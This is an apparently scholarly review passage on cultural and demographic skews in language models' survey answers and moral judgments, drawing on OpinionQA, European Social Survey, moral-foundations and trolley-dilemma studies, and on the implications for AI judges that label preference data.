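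OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model, so the two models in the table are also not a strict before-and-after pair. An intermediate model, text-davinci-001, trained on demonstrations written by people, scored almost the same with the least educated group (0.714) as with postgraduates (0.712). AI21's model was still closer to the least educated group (0.812) than to postgraduates (0.789) after training on human feedback. Such training can therefore tilt a model toward educated people, but it doesn't always do so.

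The backgrounds of the people who gave the feedback are one plausible cause. OpenAI had reported that its labellers were mostly young people with college degrees, and hardly any were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues note the match between the labellers and the groups the models resemble, but do not claim to have traced the models' opinions to the labellers, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

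Education was also the trait on which the feedback-trained models were most consistent across topics. On other traits, the groups they resembled changed with the topic. Even the models that gave generally liberal answers were closer to conservatives on religion. A judge with such mixed leanings could skew labels in one direction on questions about work and in another on questions about religion.

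### Newer models on the same polls

The tilt toward wealthier Americans does not appear in a later test of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2, Mistral Large, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5. According to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), all five were slightly less similar to people with incomes of at least $100,000 than to those with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000, with average similarity scores of 82.3 and 83.8 out of 100. The scores were 85.1 for young adults and 82.7 for people aged 65 or over.

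These models wrote out a percentage for each answer option, whereas Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. A model that writes out percentages may be estimating what people think instead of giving its own answer, which would make its answers less extreme and bring it closer to every group. The later result is therefore weak evidence that the tilt has gone, though it does show that the tilt depends on how researchers ask.

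Other researchers have applied OpinionQA to a model trained on a public's principles and to reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that the reward models were closest to less-educated people from the American South.

A model can also score high on the formula while failing to tell groups apart. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had models answer four WVS questions as each of hundreds of short personas, which specified country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested six open models, each as released and after further training on German and on Mexican survey answers, as well as Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

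Across 164 combinations of model version, question and answering method, the median score on the formula was about 0.83. The researchers also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey differed most in the models' answers. The median score on this check was about 0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' answers were roughly right for the average group, but the differences they showed between groups mostly didn't match those in the survey.

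Da Silva and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Boelaert and co-authors, and this result supports the earlier paper's view that the groups a model misrepresents vary by model and topic. The result concerns personas, so it doesn't contradict the WEIRD pattern in default answers. But it is a problem for an AI judge that must estimate how the public behind a principle would choose, especially if that public is divided.

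### Country and social traits in the European Social Survey

OpinionQA covers one country, and most studies of other countries treat each national public as a single group. In August 2026, Wightman, Bied and De Bie combined the two approaches in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the latest complete wave of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, interviewed in 2023 and 2024.

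One study put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten versions of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and the study used the most frequent answer. The main analysis left out eight questions that at least one model always refused or failed to answer.

The score compares the model with one person at a time. For each question, it is 1 minus the gap between their answers divided by the number of options, and these values are averaged over the questions. This is close to the OpinionQA formula but uses single answers instead of distributions. Wightman and colleagues then calculated how far each group's average score was above or below the average for all respondents, and averaged that difference over the ten models.

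| Trait | Highest and lowest groups | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most and least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women and men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. White-collar respondents scored higher than manual workers, and less religious people scored higher than more religious people. Age had no general pattern, since some models were closer to the young and others to the old.

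The difference is largest between countries, but a set of 30 countries is more likely to include extremes than a handful of income categories. Countries also differ in the makeup of their populations. If Sweden had more graduates than Bulgaria, for instance, an education effect could look like a country effect.

To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 traits, including education, income, age and religion. People whose traits were common in Europe but rare in their own country counted for more. The gaps between countries barely shrank. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The reweighted countries matched least closely on religious denomination, so religion may explain a little more of the country gap than these figures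 suggest.

When predicting each person's score, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 social traits together. Combining country and traits explained between 28% and 43%, so each adds information that the other lacks.

But for most models, country explained much less than the social traits on a narrower set of 21 questions, which ask how much respondents resemble someone who, for example, values tradition or wants to be rich. The full set also covers climate change, trust, gender equality and gay rights, on which national politics and media may have more influence. Whether nationality or social position matters more in a judge's decisions could likewise depend on whether the judge is comparing responses about personal character or public controversies.

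The study does not show which social trait matters most. It separates country from the 15 traits taken together, but it does not separate education, income and religion from one another. Educated people tend to earn more, so the education and income gaps partly reflect the same people.

The formula's tendency to favor moderate answers matters here too. Some models, including Mistral Large, often chose the middle of the scale, which brings them closer to people who avoid extreme answers. Wightman and colleagues checked the results for a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint, and found that midpoint answers could explain some of the group differences but not the main ones.

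### The evidence for W, E and R

The case for the W in WEIRD rests on comparisons between countries. Models' default answers are closest to public opinion in mostly Western countries, training moved open models toward American opinion relative to Chinese, Jordanian and Nigerian opinion, and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria remains after adjusting for the demographics of each population. But Sweden is also much richer than Bulgaria, and that adjustment does not account for national wealth. The regression by Qi and colleagues did control for national income, and being Western only just remained significant. The evidence supports the claim that models lean toward Western opinion, but it is much less clear that they do so because the countries are Western rather than because they are rich.

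The evidence that models resemble rich populations, the R in WEIRD, is strong when comparing countries but weaker when comparing people within them. National income was the best predictor in the same regression. Within Europe's countries, financially comfortable people are closer to current models than those who struggle. In the United States, the income gap was small in 2023, and in the 2025 test lower-income people were closer to the models.

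Within countries, there is better evidence that language models resemble educated people (the E in WEIRD) than that they resemble rich people (the R). Educated people's opinions were closer to those of several feedback-trained models in the United States in 2023 and to those of current commercial models in Europe, and in the American data this held across most topics. Base models and reward models showed the opposite pattern, so the resemblance to educated people doesn't hold for language models in general. Neither study compared people with the same income but different schooling, which would show whether education itself makes the difference.

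## What moral questionnaires and dilemmas show

An opinion poll records what people think of divorce or immigration, but usually not why. Two people may both disapprove of a pupil who insults a teacher, one because the insult hurt and the other because pupils owe teachers respect. Moral psychologists try to measure how much weight people give each kind of reason. This weighing is closer to what an AI judge does, because the judge must decide which features of two responses matter and how much. In the earlier example of the job abroad, both responses were respectful, and the choice depended on how much the parents' wishes counted against the daughter's.

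### The five moral foundations

Much of this research uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his co-authors developed. According to the editorial *Culture and morality*, Haidt subdivided Shweder's ethics of autonomy, community and divinity into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals. The other three hold groups together, so psychologists call them the binding foundations. In the United States, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five about equally.

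The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, six for each foundation, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 5. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong, such as "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority" (reproduced in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, 2026). In the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn."

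Some psychologists doubted that the five scores mean the same thing in every population. In 2023, Atari and his co-authors published a revised questionnaire, drawing on evidence from 25 populations. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) describe it as 36 statements that people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each one fits them. The revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions.

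*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) reports that people's answers to the revised questionnaire differ between countries mainly on authority, loyalty and purity. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers 90 societies, suggests a reason for such differences. People in different societies largely agreed on which concerns a behaviour raises, such as whether it is vulgar or inconsiderate, but gave those concerns different weight. Societies with a more individualistic morality tolerated vulgar behaviour more and inconsiderate behaviour less. Similarly, an AI judge might recognize disrespect as reliably as the public does but give it less weight.

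### Questionnaire scores of early models

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the original questionnaire to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. They asked each question 50 times and kept the most frequent answer. They compared the models' scores with published scores from 1,613 anonymous visitors to a psychology website, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students, all grouped by political leaning. To measure the distance between a model and a group, they added up the gaps between their scores on the five foundations.

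| Model | Nearest group | Distance from it | Distance from liberal American students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | Conservative American students | 2.60 | 7.37 |
| GPT-3 Curie | Conservative Korean students | 3.50 | 6.53 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Conservative website visitors | 1.23 | 4.83 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Moderate Korean students | 1.82 | 3.87 |
| PaLM | Conservative Korean students | 0.90 | 4.38 |

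No model was closest to a liberal group, and three were closest to Koreans. This seems to contradict the survey results, in which models gave secular or tolerant answers that were closest to those of rich Western countries.

The evenness of the scores may explain much of the contradiction. DaVinci2 rated care and fairness highest and authority lowest, but the differences were small, and conservatives also have fairly even scores. A model that rated every item nearly the same, whatever the items were about, would have even scores too. A model could therefore resemble conservatives on this questionnaire because it hardly distinguished between the foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the training text contained completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives.

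DaVinci3, the only model in the table that OpenAI is believed to have trained with human feedback, was nearest to moderates. DaVinci2 most resembled one group of website visitors, and DaVinci3 was further from that group than DaVinci2 was. This fits the opinion polls, where models trained with human feedback often moved away from every human group, but a single pair of models is weak evidence.

Münker gave the revised questionnaire to six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, telling each model to answer as a person from each of 19 cultural contexts in turn. This tests how well a model can estimate a public's morality, not what the model answers by default. Llama 3.1 8B barely distinguished between countries on authority and loyalty, where people differ most. Münker concludes that models understate moral diversity, but his results differ sharply by model. Mistral 7B's answers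 differed significantly between countries on only 2 of the 36 items, while Qwen2.5 7B's differed on 34.

The countries that models represented well were not consistently Western. Qwen2.5 7B came close to South African answers, and Japan was difficult for every model. The exact distances should be read with caution. Münker describes them as average gaps between answers on a five-point scale, where the largest possible gap is 4, but reports one of 4.335.

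### Verdicts on short cases

Psychologists also measure the foundations with vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone doing something wrong. Clifford and co-authors wrote a widely used set in 2015 and designed each vignette to show a violation of a single foundation. In one about authority, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. People rate each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The set also covers liberty, which Haidt and others later proposed as a sixth foundation.

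Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 of these vignettes and compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The gap was largest for loyalty. At most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, giving less weight to loyalty and authority.

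This is the direction expected from a WEIRD skew, but the models went further in it than the Americans did instead of matching them. A public that gives the binding foundations more weight than Americans do would presumably differ even more from the models, although Kirgis had no data from other countries to test this. The American ratings were also about a decade old, and everyday norms have become more permissive over time, so Americans today might rate some of the acts less harshly too.

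Kirgis offers a narrower explanation for the result on loyalty. In many of the loyalty vignettes, the disloyal person is being honest, like the employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Developers train models to favour honesty, which could lower the ratings for disloyalty without making the models give less weight to groups in general. If so, a judge might undervalue loyalty only where it conflicts with honesty. That would still affect many contested comparisons, such as one between two responses to someone asking whether to report a relative.

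The foundations also group somewhat differently in models than in people. Across the models, ratings for loyalty, authority and purity tended to rise and fall together, as the theory predicts. But ratings for care rose with those for authority and purity, and were not strongly related to ratings for fairness, which the theory groups with care.

In the 2026 conference paper *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek V-3 on 90 vignettes, five times each. Averaged over the six models, violations of fairness scored 2.86 and violations of loyalty 1.50. The low loyalty score alone is not evidence of skew, because Kirgis found that people and models rank the moral foundations in roughly the same order. DeepSeek gave the harshest ratings overall, but even this Chinese-developed model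 scored violations of care and fairness above those of group-oriented foundations such as loyalty.

Oliver and colleagues also measured how stable the ratings were when the test was repeated. They used the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when a model gives each vignette the same rating every time and the vignettes' ratings differ from one another. Averaging their results over the six models gives 0.82 for purity, 0.44 for authority and 0.39 for loyalty. Part of this difference could arise because the loyalty vignettes all received similar ratings, which lowers the correlation even when a model is fairly steady. In an AI judge, unsteady ratings on authority would mostly add noise to the labels, while consistently low ratings would bias them.

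The newest models in these two studies date from the first half of 2025, so it isn't known whether the movement away from the American average continued in 2026 models.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and co-authors published in 2018, is closer to a judge's task than vignettes are, because participants chose between two options instead of rating how wrong one act was. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for example a boy or an elderly man. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters and found that the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

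*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tests 19 models on 460 such dilemmas in 107 languages, with the two options in both orders. For each model it calculates six preferences, measured as the share of cases in which the model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and high-status people over low-status people. A model's misalignment is the straight-line distance between its six shares and those of the human respondents, which can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). To compare languages with countries, the paper weights each language by its number of speakers in the country.

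Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, had a misalignment below 0.6. GPT-4o mini had the highest, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side, which the measure penalizes heavily. If 70% of people choose the first option on all six dimensions, a model that always sides with this majority has a misalignment of 0.3 × √6 = 0.73, while a model that tosses a coin scores 0.2 × √6 = 0.49. A model can therefore have high misalignment even if it agrees with the majority in every country. Such firmness would still matter in a judge that records only the winner, because it would turn a public's 70–30 split into a unanimous label.

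The models' closeness to a country was not strongly linked to how developed the country was, unlike in Atari and colleagues' survey results. The closest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic and 0.58 in English. These dilemmas give little support for a WEIRD skew, but they mostly avoid the subjects where the survey skew was largest, such as sexuality and religion, so the two results need not conflict.

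The language of the question changed the models' choices, but not along cultural lines. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, one group included English, Finnish and Chinese, and another included Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. The model valued animals' lives more in the group that included Georgian and Filipino than in the other groups. Some of this variation may come from wording, since the team translated the dilemmas with Google Translate. When they gave two Llama models five paraphrases of a dilemma in the same language, at least four of the paraphrases produced the same choice in only about 76% of cases.

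*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested five models in ten languages and also reports differences between languages. But it found that Llama 3 was especially far from human preferences and tended to save fewer people rather than more, while Jin and colleagues found Llama 3 models among the closest to people. The set-up may explain the disagreement. Jin and colleagues listed the options as bullet points because they had noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving", and they supplied the opening words of the answer because models tended to avoid a clear choice. If details like these can reverse a preference as basic as saving more lives, a match with any country's preferences in one set-up is weak evidence of a match in another.

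### From questionnaire scores to verdicts

A questionnaire score helps predict an AI judge's choices only if the model judges particular cases in line with that score. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the original questionnaire and the vignettes. Each model was reasonably consistent within each test. But the models did not reliably give their harshest judgments to violations of the foundations they had rated as important on the questionnaire.

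Some mismatch is also normal in people. Oliver and colleagues cite research in which abstract thinking strengthened people's concern for care and fairness, while concrete thinking strengthened the binding foundations. They also report that Ji and co-authors found that neither test predicted how models chose between moral statements, a task much closer to judging.

Abdulhai and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding from an experiment on charitable giving that questionnaire scores are related to behaviour elsewhere. They looked for prompts that raised DaVinci2's score on one moral foundation, then asked the model, under each prompt, how much it would donate to Save the Children. The average was $145 with the loyalty prompt, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", and $88 with the care prompt, "You do not like to cause harm." However, a sentence about self-sacrifice could raise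 donations directly, without changing how the model weighs loyalty. Telling the model that it was politically conservative also cut the average to $24, even though conservatives tend to value loyalty and authority, and the prompts for both had raised donations.

Because questionnaire scores and verdicts can differ, a model could rate authority low on a questionnaire but still apply it faithfully when a rule calls for it. Suppose a public writes the principle "Choose the response that better upholds parents' authority", and a 16-year-old asks about a concert that her father has forbidden. One response suggests asking him to reconsider and accepting his answer, while the other suggests going with friends and explaining afterwards. The judge only has to recognize which response defers to the father, so its own rating of authority should make no difference.

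Some evidence suggests that models can recognize authority without giving it much weight. Oliver and colleagues asked for a one-sentence justification of every rating, and a simple keyword count identified the foundation the vignette was meant to violate in more than half of the 2,700 justifications. That is well above chance, though a model could score well by repeating words from the vignette. They also cite contrary work by Coleman and co-authors, in which models recognized care and fairness more readily than authority and purity. A judge that sometimes failed to notice deference would misapply even a clear rule about it.

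Instructions can also change how much weight a model gives to authority, so a low default score is not fixed. The prompt "You believe in traditional roles" produced DaVinci2's highest authority score relative to the other foundations. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one persona raised models' average scores for both authority and purity. But none of these experiments gave a model an explicit rule about authority and checked whether its choices followed the rule, so it is plausible but unproven that models would apply such a rule faithfully.

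Such a test would need two kinds of pairs. The first kind, like the pair about the concert, would show whether the judge recognizes and obeys the rule. The second kind would use a looser principle, such as "Choose the most respectful response", and the test would compare the judge's choices with those of the public that wrote the principle. A judge could make no errors on the first kind and still favour the daughter over her parents throughout the second.

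## Whether survey answers reveal stable values

The second premise is that models' answers to value questions reflect a tendency stable enough to show in other tasks. A model might rate the acceptability of divorce at 9 out of 10 because it has a stable tendency to favour individual choice. It should then give similar answers when researchers reword the question or ask for advice about a marriage. The 9 might also result from the format, for example if the model often picks high numbers whatever they stand for. Or the model might be predicting what a typical web text would say, in which case its answer should change with the kind of text the prompt resembles.

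The premise can hold even if a model does not have values as a person does. A judge that only imitated American writing would produce the same skewed labels as one with convictions, provided that the imitation carried over to judging. The premise would be more doubtful if the skew in survey answers were an artefact of the questionnaire, because the skew might then disappear when the task changed.

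### Answer order and neutral options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much format alone changes models' answers. They gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and listed the four answer options in both orders, such as from "very important" to "not at all important" and the reverse. They also varied whether the model replied with an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

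A model can produce such shifts by favouring one position in the list. If it always picks the top option, it looks devout when that option is "very important" and secular when researchers reverse the list. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews several examples. Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-4 chose the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and that only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and co-authors found that 43 models favoured the option labelled "A", and that the answers moved toward uniform randomness once they corrected for order and labels.

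Bias toward certain answer positions or numbers is a problem for the cultural-map studies. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the opening instruction in 30 ways but kept the question itself fixed, so their averages could still contain this bias.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and co-authors that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries. When the team added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, which suggests that the survey result was an artefact of forced choice. But an AI judge normally has to choose between two responses, so such a preference could still skew its labels. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its choices would avoid this only if the judge gave each response about 50%.

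Another of the team's experiments was closer to judging. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions, and the five models rated them. Switching between comparing two letters and rating each separately changed the average by at most 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for a justification had much larger effects on some dimensions. It shifted the average by 0.770 for long-term versus short-term orientation, but by only 0.015 for acceptance of hierarchy. A judge's cultural leanings could therefore depend on whether developers ask it to explain its choices.

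### Forced choices and free answers

If the answer options cause the skew, it should disappear when models answer without them. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, removed the options from the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It measures politics rather than culture, but includes statements about authority, religion and sex.

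Ten of the 12 earlier studies reviewed had pressed models to choose an option. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT versions tested never chose one, and the most compliant of the ten models tested chose one for only 75.8% of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were simple refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaced a balanced response with a one-sided one.

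Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B about each statement in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". When the statement was that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, GPT-3.5's answer was "agree" if the prompt asked for its "thoughts" but "disagree" if it asked for its "view". Answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and on 14 for Mistral. Each model's largest shift in overall position was greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

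The team then asked the two models to write short texts, such as a blog post, taking a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5's majority position changed on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. One possible cause is a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Dorner and co-authors in which models taking personality tests endorsed both a statement and its opposite, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 scale points. The models may also have disagreed too readily when writing freely.

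Most changes on the social axis (84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for Mistral) were toward the libertarian end. The two models' lean toward personal freedom therefore did not depend on the multiple-choice format, although their answers to many individual statements did.

### Predicting what people would write

A base model asked about religion may imitate a priest in one context and a student in another. Röttger and colleagues discuss Shanahan and co-authors' view that such a model contains many possible characters instead of one with fixed opinions. Later training gives chat models more definite defaults. The models that Röttger's team tested appeared to fall between many characters and one with fixed opinions. They answered consistently on some statements, but their answers on others resembled draws from a range of opinions.

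The usual prompt tells models to answer as an average human being, which makes it harder to determine whether their answers reveal stable values. A model that followed this instruction literally would estimate humanity's opinion instead of giving its own. Most models' answers were far from the average country's, so they would be poor estimates.

A skilled predictor of text should also answer like Nigerians when told that the speaker is Nigerian. When Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as typical people from each of 15 countries, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Optimized prompts reduced the ratio to 1.94. Comparing single model answers with national averages probably inflates these ratios, since averages tend to be less extreme. Still, the result suggests that the models' answers are not simply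 accurate predictions of what people from a given country would say.

Models may also have memorized the WVS, whose questions and results have been public for decades. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason and still found models closer to richer and more Western publics. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole skew.

### How answers are generated and compared

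Even with a fixed questionnaire, the measured distance between a model's answers and a country's depends on how researchers generate the model's. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, while sampling draws words at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two methods using 143 WVS questions and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

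His main measure was the mean squared difference. He squared the gap between the model's average answer and a country's on each question, then averaged the results over all questions. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the comparison. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its difference from the United States was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. Depending on the decoding method, the same model was either about as close to Americans as some other Western publics are, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

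A stable mean squared difference required about 100 samples, but most of the earlier studies that Libovický lists used between one and ten. For Llama 3, the mean squared difference correlated at only 0.276 with a measure that compares the full distribution of answers. A claim that one model is closer to Americans than another could therefore reverse when researchers switch measures.

### How answers fit together

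People's values link their answers to different questions. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Suppose half of a public holds each view, and mostly the same people hold both. A model could give each answer in 50% of its runs with no correlation between the two. It would match the public on each question without reflecting the values that link the answers.

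Libovický measured such links by correlating the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and then calculating the distance between the tables of correlations. Distances ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. The setting in which Mistral best matched people's average answers, with a difference of 0.022, had a distance of 1.62. Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, perhaps partly because each run put the whole questionnaire into one conversation, where earlier answers could influence later ones.

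In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked each question separately and also found a mismatch. They used the small model Phi-3 to imitate ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 WVS questions. One version was given a description of the group, and another was trained on Reddit posts by its members. The Reddit-trained version came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions. But its pattern of links between answers to different questions correlated only 0.090 with the human pattern, compared with 0.158 for the prompted version. The patterns from two random halves of the human sample correlated 0.999. Both versions were imitating groups, so the experiment does not show how a model's default answers fit together.

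Inferring a model's views on one topic from its views on another is risky because the two are often only weakly linked. Khan and colleagues tested this inference with Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They grouped 65 countries using some of the dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. With few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both human survey data and answers from country-prompted models. If a person or model resembles Swedes on sexuality, that is therefore weak evidence of a resemblance on work or authority.

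### Refusals and scales that differ between countries

Refusals remove some of the most informative questions from the comparison. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and most of the eight questions excluded from the main analysis concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. The remaining questions may understate or overstate the skew. An AI judge cannot easily avoid these topics, since it may have to choose between two responses about abortion even if it would decline to rate abortion in a survey.

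Answers also varied when the same question was repeated, more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs for 76.9% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so for 15.1%. Checks that allowed for this variation gave similar results to the main analysis.

Human survey answers may also be hard to compare, because a scale may not measure the same thing in every population. A scale that does has measurement invariance. This requires the same questions to go together everywhere (configural invariance) and to reflect the underlying value equally strongly (metric invariance). For instance, signing a petition might reflect a taste for self-expression in a country where it is safe, but mostly willingness to take risks in one where the police punish it. The same low score would then mean different things in the two countries.

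According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that the WVS value scales lack both kinds of invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. A model's distance from Sweden on the cultural map is therefore easier to interpret than its distance from Jordan. The critique applies mainly to the combined scales, not to answers on single questions. If Jordanians rate divorce as less acceptable than a model does, that difference remains, although translation and local customs could affect it.

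Other research cited by Wightman and colleagues found better invariance for the European Social Survey's 21 questions about personal values, which makes them the part of the survey best suited to comparing countries. On these questions, country mattered much less than social traits for most models, so they give weaker support for a mainly national skew than the full set of questions does.

### What survives averaging

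The main reply to these criticisms is that averaging many answers shrinks random errors but leaves a consistent lean. If irrelevant influences independently shift each answer by about 1 point, the typical error in an average of n answers is about 1/√n points, which is 0.32 for 10 answers and 0.1 for 100. A lean of half a point could easily go unnoticed in a single answer but would be clear in the average of 100.

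Independence between answers is the hardest condition to meet. Repeating a prompt 20 times keeps the same wording and option order, so any bias they cause remains. In an analysis by Žatuchin, cited by Didenko and colleagues, going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Varying the wording, option order and questions helps more.

Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio shows what a single round of questions can and cannot establish. For each model and question, they calculated

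NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_models

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over repeated runs, σ_prompt is that over reworded prompts, and σ_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question, and for 6 of the 10 questions put to GPT-4o. In these cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models.

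But the ratio can be high even when the model's difference from most countries is real, because the denominator contains no data on people. Suppose every model rates the acceptability of abortion between 8 and 9 while most countries average below 5. Modest noise would push the ratio above 1 because the models differ so little, yet they would all be far from most countries. A high ratio therefore gives more reason to doubt rankings of models by single questions than to doubt a skew the models share.

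The models' shared lean toward self-expression was fairly robust in the same study. Friendly and combative prompts shifted the average model further toward self-expression and secular values. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by Rozado that models' political leanings kept the same direction across different tests.

Moderate answers do not explain the lean well. Although *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every cultural dimension, several models on the cultural map fell outside the range of human populations.

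Didenko and colleagues tested stability across 20 models, using scenarios with two legitimate courses of action. They varied the topic and the role assigned to the model, and also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second randomness setting. The models' ranking on each value axis stayed broadly the same, even where scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Such rankings can help developers find which of several judges leans furthest toward individualism, but not how far any judge is from the Kenyan public, since that depends on the scores themselves.

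### Consensus among models

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests whether a group's answers reflect a shared outlook. It correlates the answers of every pair of respondents, then finds the single pattern that best explains their agreement. Respondents who fit this pattern better get more weight in the estimated consensus answer. The share of agreement that the pattern explains measures the strength of the consensus.

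In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to WVS answers from ten countries and to answers from ten models, each prompted in six ways to represent those countries. The table gives the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer matched the human one after rounding, and how much stronger the models' consensus was than the humans'. A negative number means the models' consensus was weaker.

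| Topic | Match, ethnically diverse countries | Match, less diverse countries | Extra consensus, diverse | Extra consensus, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.228 | 0.121 |
| Science and technology | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.440 | 0.360 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.337 | 0.495 | −0.101 | −0.216 |

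The models agreed with one another more than people did on ten of the 12 topics in the diverse countries and on eight in the others, so their answers are unlikely to be mostly random. On science and technology, however, the models largely agreed on answers that differed from the public's. Agreement among models is therefore evidence that they share a tendency, but not that their answers are accurate, and the tendency could still include shared reactions to the format.

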